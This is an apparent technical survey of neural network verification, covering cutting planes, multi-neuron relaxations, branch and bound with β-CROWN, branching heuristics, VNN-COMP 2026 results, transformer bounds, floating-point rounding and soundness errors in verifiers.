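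The cuts come from an ordinary mixed-integer solver with its case splitting switched off. Such a solver often can't verify a large network by itself, but it can produce good cuts quickly. It runs on the CPU while a GPU does the back-substitution and explores many cases in parallel.

Zhang and colleagues report that GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every query in the oval20 benchmark, in less than 5 seconds on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many queries as the best tool in VNN-COMP 2021, an international competition for neural network verifiers. These results measure cuts and case splitting together, so they don't show how tight a single relaxation with cuts would be.

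This approach still needs a mixed-integer solver, which limits it on large networks. BICCOS, introduced in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), instead derives cuts from the verifier's own search. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs at which neurons A and B are on and neuron C is off. Any violating input must then differ from this pattern in at least one place, so it satisfies δA + δB + (1 − δC) ≤ 2. This cut may exclude real inputs, but only those for which the verifier has already proved the property. The paper reports that BICCOS can solve benchmarks that earlier cutting-plane methods could not scale to.

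### Joint constraints for a few neurons

Computing joint constraints for every unstable neuron takes a long time, and many of them may not affect the query. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore compute them for only two or three neurons at a time. They choose these neurons with a score adapted from the rules other verifiers use to decide which neuron to split.

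The verifier first runs DeepPoly and selects the neurons with the highest scores from a single layer. It then bounds linear combinations of these neurons with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, at least two of them nonzero. There are 4 such combinations for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four, so the method stops at three neurons. For each combination, the verifier computes a bound for every on/off pattern of the selected neurons and keeps the loosest, so that the result holds for all patterns. Linear programs then use the new constraints to tighten the intervals, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds.

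On a small demonstration network whose output is always positive, DeepPoly's lower bound is −0.15, so the proof fails. Eight joint bounds on two neurons raise the lower bound to 0.1. Twelve bounds that cover all the unstable neurons give the same result.

Shmuel and Katz added the method to the verifier Marabou and tested it on 344 robustness queries for MNIST networks with 280 to 800 hidden neurons. They also implemented a version that computes joint constraints for nearly all unstable neurons. Most of the networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small factor instead of replacing them with 0. The table gives the number of queries that Marabou solved within 235 minutes, depending on how it computed its initial bounds:

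| Activations in the network | Queries | DeepPoly | Selected neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

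The selective version solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly, but 65 of these came from one network. The version with nearly all neurons was usually too slow, although it solved every query for the network with products and softmax. On many easy queries, plain DeepPoly was fastest because the extra bounds were unnecessary.

These numbers support selecting neurons carefully, at least within Marabou. They don't show that the method is better than kPoly or PRIMA, because the slower version it was compared with is the paper's own implementation. Shmuel and Katz leave a comparison with those verifiers, and tests on other datasets, to future work.

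### The limit of working layer by layer

As explained earlier, some networks remain out of reach however many neurons of a layer a relaxation links. In the two-arm example by Mao and colleagues, the inputs x1 and x2 come from the same square as before, and the first hidden layer has two neurons:

- a = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
- b = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

The rest of the network computes |a − 1| + |b − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. The true minimum is 1. If both neurons are on, then a + b = −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is at least 2 − (a + b) ≥ 1. If one of them is off, its term is 1 and the other is at least 0.

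The tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation takes the exact convex hull at every layer. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce the tips of the two arms, (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the hull also contains their midpoint, a = b = 1. The lower bound is therefore at most 0.

Constraints from later layers can't remove the midpoint, because each layer's constraints must be sound for every point the relaxation passes to it, and the midpoint is one of them. Excluding it would require a constraint that connects the later layers directly to the inputs.

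The theorem generalises this example. For any convex input region with more than one point and any number T, there is a ReLU network for which even the best layer-by-layer relaxation gives a lower bound at least T below the true minimum. The proof needs only one input x that varies over [−1, 1]. The neurons p = ReLU(x + 1) and q = ReLU(x) trace a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). The function 2T·|p − 1| + 2T·|q − 0.5| is at least T everywhere on this path. But the straight line between the path's two ends passes through (1, 0.5), where the function is 0.

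k-ReLU and PRIMA approximate this best relaxation, so the theorem applies to them. It does not apply to GCP-CROWN, whose cuts may link any layers and could in principle describe the convex hull of the whole network.

### Rewriting the network

Mao and colleagues describe two ways to make the best layer-by-layer relaxation exact. One is to rewrite the network without changing what it computes. If m and M are the true minimum and maximum of an output y, the rewritten network appends:

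m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − M)

This leaves every real output unchanged, since all of them lie between m and M. The pre-activations of the two new ReLUs always differ by M − m, so their outputs differ by at least 0 and at most M − m. These are linear constraints on two neurons of the same layer, and the neurons' joint convex hull satisfies them. The relaxed final output therefore also lies between m and M, however loose the earlier bounds on y were.

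In the example, m = 1 and M = 2, so the new lower bound is 1 instead of 0. Using this as a verification method would be circular, because it requires the exact bounds in advance. But it shows that every continuous piecewise linear function has a network for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact. Triangles don't have this property, and the maximum of two numbers is a counterexample.

For the maximum, a much weaker relaxation is enough. The network q + ReLU(p − q) computes max(p, q). With p and q in [0, 1], it has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU has no others to group with it and gives the same upper bound as the triangle, 1.5. Linking the ReLU to the value q in the same layer gives ReLU(p − q) ≤ 1 − q, and adding q to both sides gives the exact maximum of 1. The method by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues produces the same inequality from the inputs p and q.

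### Partitioning the input

The other remedy is to divide the input region into convex pieces and bound each piece separately. Mao and colleagues prove that the best layer-by-layer relaxation is exact on a piece if the set of values the piece produces is convex after every layer, because taking convex hulls then adds no points that the network cannot produce. If every piece meets this condition, the lowest of their lower bounds is the exact minimum for the whole region.

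In the two-arm example, three pieces are enough to find the true minimum:

- Where b is off, its term is 1, so the output is |a − 1| + 1, which is at least 1 even in the relaxation.
- Where b is on and a is off, the same argument applies with the roles exchanged.
- Where both are on, a + b is at most 1, so the later ReLUs are stable and the output is exactly 2 − (a + b).

The midpoint a = b = 1 no longer appears, because its two parents (2, 0) and (0, 2) belong to different pieces.

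Single-neuron relaxations can also become exact if the verifier splits the input into enough pieces, but they may need many more pieces than multi-neuron relaxations do. For the maximum of d numbers in [0, 1], computed by comparing two at a time, Mao and colleagues show that splitting with a single-neuron relaxation leads to 2^(d−1) cases. The best layer-by-layer relaxation needs no splitting, and its number of constraints grows linearly with d. For general networks, however, finding suitable pieces and computing the joint hulls can both take a lot of computation, and they leave a practical algorithm to future work.

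## Splitting ReLUs into cases, and what verifiers achieve today

A verifier can remove the error from relaxing a ReLU by treating the inputs that switch the neuron on separately from those that switch it off. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation. Most complete verifiers now combine this splitting with fast linear bounds, a method known as branch and bound.

### Branch and bound on the example

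The standard procedure, which Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, set out before improving on it, has four steps:

1. Bound the query with a fast verifier such as DeepPoly. If the bound proves the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and create two cases, one in which it is on and one in which it is off.
3. Bound each case, and discard it if the bound proves the property there.
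4. Split every remaining case on another neuron and repeat, until no case remains or a real violation turns up.

The two cases together cover every input, so a property that holds in both holds for the whole region.

Take the query "x7 stays below 3" again. It is true, but DeepPoly can't prove it because its upper bound is exactly 3. Suppose the verifier splits x3 first:

- With x3 off, x5 is 0, so x7 = x6 ≤ x4/2 + 1, which is at most 2. This settles the case.
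- With x3 on, x5 equals x3, so x7 ≤ x3 + x4/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. This reaches 3 at the input (1, 1).

Splitting x3 alone therefore leaves the overall bound at 3. The verifier now splits the second case on x4:

- With x3 and x4 on, x7 = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- With x3 on and x4 off, x7 = x1 + x2, again at most 2.

The overall bound is now 2, the true maximum. The verifier computed five bounds, one for the original query and one for each of four cases. It didn't need to split x4 in the case where x3 is off.

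A split can also make other neurons stable. With x3 off, x8 = −x6 is never positive, so the third unstable neuron is off too. With x4 off, x8 = x5 is never negative, so the third neuron is on.

In the worst case, a network with k unstable neurons still requires 2^k final cases, or about a billion for k = 30. Branch and bound is fast only if it can prove cases early, because proving a case after d splits saves the verifier from checking up to 2^(k−d) on/off patterns separately.

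### How β-CROWN uses the splits

Fixing a neuron as on replaces its ReLU with y = x and restricts the case to inputs that give x ≥ 0. Plain back-substitution ignores this restriction and evaluates its final expression over the whole input box.

As a result, a split can make a bound worse. Before any split, DeepPoly's lower bound on x7 was 0. With x3 and x4 both on, x7 = 2·x1, which can be as low as −2 over the input square. The inputs where x7 = −2 are outside this case, since adding x3 ≥ 0 and x4 ≥ 0 gives 2·x1 ≥ 0.

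β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, brings the restrictions into back-substitution. It gives each split constraint a weight β ≥ 0, much as GCP-CROWN later did for cuts. To bound x7 from below in this case, the verifier subtracts β3·x3 + β4·x4, which is never negative here:

x7 ≥ 2·x1 − β3·(x1 + x2) − β4·(x1 − x2) = (2 − β3 − β4)·x1 + (β4 − β3)·x2

The bound is −2 when both weights are 0. When both are 1, the inputs cancel and the bound is 0, which is the exact minimum. For a neuron that is off, x is at most 0, so the verifier adds β·x instead of subtracting it.

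The verifier improves the weights and the slopes of the lower lines together by gradient steps, as it does with cuts. Any nonnegative weights give a sound bound. Once every neuron is fixed, the network is linear, and the best weights give the same bound as a linear program with all the split constraints. Without the weights, back-substitution could fail to prove a true property even after splitting every neuron.

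### Fewer cases or faster ones

A tighter relaxation takes longer per case but may prove a case before it needs another split. If it proves every case s splits sooner, the number of cases falls by a factor of about 2^s, so it saves time overall if each bound takes less than 2^s times as long to compute.

In the example, the joint constraint x5 + x6 ≤ x1 + 1 proves that x7 stays below 3 without splitting any ReLU. But on the 9 × 200 MNIST network, kPoly took about 500 times as long per image as DeepPoly. At that rate, it would have to save about nine levels of splitting to be worthwhile in a branch-and-bound search. This explains why the fastest verifiers start from linear bounds and tighten them with methods that run well on graphics processors.

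In practice, search trees are far smaller than the worst case. Ren and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines optimised slopes with split constraints, on five networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The tree sizes they list range from 163 to 2,535.

They also found that a split made the computed bound worse in 0.1% to 3.4% of the steps from a case to one of its subcases, depending on the network. This can happen because α,β-CROWN searches for new slopes in every case, and the new relaxation need not lie inside the old one.

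Since the bound almost always improves along a path of successive splits, a verifier need not compute it after every split. Ren and colleagues used this observation to build BMiner, which fixes several neurons at once, and more at each step, until it reaches a case it can prove. It then uses binary search to find the earliest provable case on the path. A second version predicts where that case lies from how quickly the bound has been rising. On 500 queries, BMiner reduced the average running time by 17% to 30%.

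### Which neuron to split

Splitting a poorly chosen neuron first can double the work. If the verifier in the example split x8 first, the bound on x7 would stay at 3 in both cases, because the false point x5 = x6 = 1.5 has x8 = 0 and so belongs to both. The verifier would then have to split x3 and x4 twice, once in each case.

BaBSR, a widely used branching rule, uses a simplified relaxation to estimate how much splitting each neuron would improve the bounds, then picks the neuron with the highest score. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) uses these scores to make a shortlist, then recomputes the bounds for each split on the list before choosing one.

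In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take this idea further by simulating two levels of splits. This is slow, so they do it only near the top of the search tree, where a poor choice affects the most cases, and then switch to a faster rule.

In Marabou, they score a split by the numbers a and b of neurons that become stable in its two cases:

score = a·b/(a + b + 1)

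A split that stabilises nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that stabilises five in each scores about 2.3. The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because the verifier has to prove both cases, and an easy case does little to offset a hard one.

The simulation can also yield facts that hold for every input. If a neuron is on in both cases of a split, it is on throughout the region, so the verifier never has to split it. Davis and colleagues use such facts only in Marabou. In α,β-CROWN, a tighter interval for one neuron can change the choice of slopes and loosen later bounds. They report that lookahead solved 57% more queries in their best test, but typical gains were smaller.

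A different approach starts from the input at which the proof fails. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, Li, Song and Li (2026) find this input from the linear expression that back-substitution produces. The signs of its coefficients give the corner of the input box where the bound is worst. The verifier runs the real network on that corner. If the output violates the property, the search ends. Otherwise, the verifier splits one of the neurons whose relaxation error at that corner contributed most to the failure.

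In the example, the upper bound on x7 is x1 + 2, so the worst inputs have x1 = 1. The coefficient of x2 is 0, so the rule sets x2 to its lower end, −1. At (1, −1), x3 is 0 and x4 is 2. The upper line for x5 gives 1 instead of the true 0, while the line for x6 is exact, so the verifier splits x3. When x3 is on, the worst input is (1, 1), where the line for x6 is 1 too high, so the verifier splits x4 next. This is the order that solved the query above.

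Li and colleagues give an example in which a wide interval is misleading. One neuron has the interval [−2, 18] and another has [−4, 4]. The first has the larger triangle, with an area of 18 compared with 8. But at the input where the proof fails, the first neuron's pre-activation is 8 and its upper line is too high by 1, while the second's pre-activation is 0 and its upper line is too high by 2. Splitting the second neuron therefore removes the larger error. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, their method produced smaller search trees and shorter running times than established splitting rules.

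### The 2026 competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), lists 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and 6 extended benchmarks with 245 queries.

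The organisers run every tool themselves on cloud machines of equal cost. The average time limit per query ranges from 20 seconds to an hour across benchmarks. The smallest networks have a few hundred parameters, and the largest, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

The table shows regular-track results for the four highest-ranked tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline. A penalty means a wrong answer or a missing counterexample.

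| Tool | How it computes bounds | Proved | Refuted | Share solved | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with optimised slopes, split constraints and cuts | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | zonotopes, star sets, optimised slopes, mixed-integer solver | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | several kinds of zonotopes | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | abstraction of the network, linear programs | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
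| SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |

(Star sets describe a polyhedron as the image of a simpler one under a linear map.)

All four leading tools split queries into cases. For small networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass the whole query to a mixed-integer solver, along with intervals computed by α-CROWN. PyRAT splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks. Splitting the inputs works well when there are few, as in ACAS Xu, which has five. Two developers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

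SuperSimple runs an attack and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds alone. It found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The gap in proofs somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the designers of several benchmarks had removed queries that CROWN can prove by itself. On ACAS Xu, whose networks are small enough not to need a graphics processor, SuperSimple still proved only 54 of the 139 true properties.

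The results for α,β-CROWN varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 30 seconds | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 17 minutes | 8 | 12 | 1 |

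The first row shows how much verifiers have improved. When researchers first tried these ACAS Xu queries, some took days and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 within the time limit of about two minutes per query.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The image generators are the largest networks in the table, but their queries vary only five inputs. Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks to make stable neurons unstable without changing the function. In the example, the stable x7 could become 1 + ReLU(x7 − 1) − ReLU(1 − x7). This expression still equals x7, but the verifier may now have to split both new ReLUs.

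The share of benchmark queries a verifier solves is a poor guide to how it would do on a reader's own network, because benchmark designers leave out queries that are too easy or add ones known to be hard. For another benchmark, Ladner and colleagues report a test that avoids this selection by using all 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, all trained with MTL-IBP. With 1000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or 5%.

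For one of these classifiers, a wide CIFAR-10 network at a perturbation of 2/255, 14.33% of images were undecided. Its certified accuracy was 60.28%, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61% if every undecided image turned out to be robust. A narrower version had a certified accuracy of 66.04% with 6.58% undecided, so it could reach 72.62%. No one can tell which of the two networks is more robust until verifiers can settle these images.

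### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound than the networks above. Their attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input and then apply further curved functions.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows that the same constraint explosion occurs in these products. For q and k in [0, 1], the product has two upper bounds, q·k ≤ q and q·k ≤ k, and each is tighter for some inputs. Keeping both would make the number of bounds grow exponentially, so an earlier method by Shi and colleagues always used the same one of the two.

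Liu and colleagues write the smaller of the two bounds as q − ReLU(q − k). A lower bound on this ReLU gives an upper bound on the product, so they can use the line with slope λ:

q·k ≤ q − λ(q − k) = (1 − λ)·q + λ·k

Setting λ = 0 gives the first bound, and λ = 1 gives the second. A verifier can choose λ by DeepPoly's area rule or improve it by gradient steps, as for an ordinary ReLU. On six-layer transformers, the gradient version proved robustness to perturbations up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could, and the area rule to perturbations up to 1.8 times as large. Both advantages nearly disappeared on one-layer transformers.

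These transformers classify short texts as positive or negative, and each query changes the numbers that represent a single word. The largest has six layers of width 512 and fewer than 10 million weights, not counting the word representations. Liu and colleagues also verified properties of TinyBERT, a compact published model with four layers.

The models in VNN-COMP's vision transformer benchmark are smaller still, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. They classify about 60% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads and changed the type of normalisation to make verification feasible.

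GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over 17,000 times as many as the six-layer transformer. It also generates text one piece at a time instead of choosing between two labels, so even stating a useful property to verify is harder. Some researchers are working towards verifying such models. For example, Duong, Le and Nguyen (2026) propose ZonoGPT, an abstract domain for large GPT models.

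One way around the problem is to verify a small network that works alongside a language model. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier checks only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters and uses those numbers to decide, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot.

### Rounding

A property proved in exact real arithmetic can be false for the deployed network, which stores a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. Suppose a neuron computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. The exact result is 1, so a verifier could prove that the output is above 0.5. But the common 32-bit floating-point format cannot represent 16,777,217, so the first addition rounds back to 16,777,216 and the neuron outputs 0. If the hardware adds the 1 last, the output is 1 again.

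Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, so rounding errors are usually tiny. They matter most when the proved margin is close to 0, or when someone has chosen the weights to exploit them.

The verifier's own calculations also introduce rounding errors. To account for this, DeepPoly stores an interval for each coefficient instead of a single number. For example, 0.1 has no exact binary form, so the verifier stores an interval between the floating-point numbers on either side of it. It rounds lower ends down and upper ends up after every operation and uses the less favourable end for the final bound. The bound becomes slightly looser but remains valid for the exact network. To cover the deployed network, an analysis must also allow for that network's rounding, which can depend on the hardware and the order of additions.

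Fast verifiers don't always take such precautions. PyRAT can run on CPUs or GPUs, but its developers claim floating-point soundness only for analyses on CPUs. α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

Rounding has also caused problems for the competition's organisers. In earlier years, they accepted a counterexample if it violated the property to within a small tolerance. A property can be true as stated but false once its limits are relaxed, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct.

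In 2026, a counterexample's input had to lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers ran the network on it with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output missed the required violation by up to 0.0001 still earned full points but could not overrule another tool's proof. Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points in these cases. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is a rounded calculation, so the new rule makes the verdicts reproducible but not exact.

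### Errors in the verifiers themselves

A verifier is also a large program that may contain ordinary bugs. The competition's penalties only roughly indicate how common false proofs are, because they also cover invalid or missing counterexamples. Agate, an early prototype, received 955 penalties, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that wrote them out.

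False proofs are also hard to detect. The right answer to a query is generally unknown, so a false claim of proof stands unless another tool finds a counterexample. For example, SobolBox searches for the extremes of a network's output by sampling and optimisation, and reports that a property holds if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer states that such answers are unsound, but 204 of them counted as correct and SobolBox received only two penalties. On ACAS Xu, it reported that 115 properties held in this way and received no penalties.

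Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. One encodes 3-SAT problems, half of them solvable, as ReLU networks. Another, SoundnessBench, contains networks with planted counterexamples designed to be hard for standard attacks to find. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

Some mistakes are in a verifier's mathematical rules rather than its code. Researchers normally prove by hand that a new abstract transformer is sound. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, automated this proof with a tool called ProveSound. The designer writes the verifier's rules in a short special-purpose language. A version of DeepPoly that always uses λ = 0 for unstable neurons takes about 20 lines. ProveSound then uses a logic solver to check whether the rules could exclude a value that the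 network can produce.

To check the upper line of a ReLU, the solver searches for numbers l, u and x with l ≤ x ≤ u for which max(0, x) is greater than u(x − l)/(u − l). No such numbers exist when l < 0 < u, so the rule is sound in that case. If the designer forgot to treat stable neurons separately, the solver could return a counterexample such as l = 1, u = 3 and x = 1.

Rules that refer to neurons in several layers are harder to check because they must be sound for every possible network. ProveSound uses a symbolic network that stands for any part of a network to which a rule could apply. One successful check then covers networks with any number of layers. The check does not cover the program that implements the rules, which may still contain bugs or round incorrectly.

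### The region and the property

Even a correct proof covers only the inputs and the property in the query, which can be much narrower than a short description suggests. For example, the MetaRoom benchmark concerns robots whose cameras move, but its queries only allow movements of around 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) or rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. A proof for such a small range gives no guarantee for a camera that moves a centimetre.

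In safeNLP, the region is a box around the numerical representations of a sentence and some automatically generated rewordings. The proof covers every point in the box, including points that correspond to no sentence. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply, even if a human reader would see no difference in meaning.

The property can be narrow too. For an object detector in the competition, the verifier only has to show that at least one predicted box still contains the right object with enough confidence, even if the other boxes are wrong.

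A proof about a physical system also depends on how well the query describes that system. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* bounds the error of a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. In tests with real radios, the largest error was 0.082, below the proved limit of 0.128. The paper's model of a fading signal assumes that the receiver corrects the signal's strength exactly and that the remaining phase error stays within a stated limit. If either assumption fails, the signals may lie outside the region the proof covers, and the network's error could exceed the proved limit without contradicting the proof.
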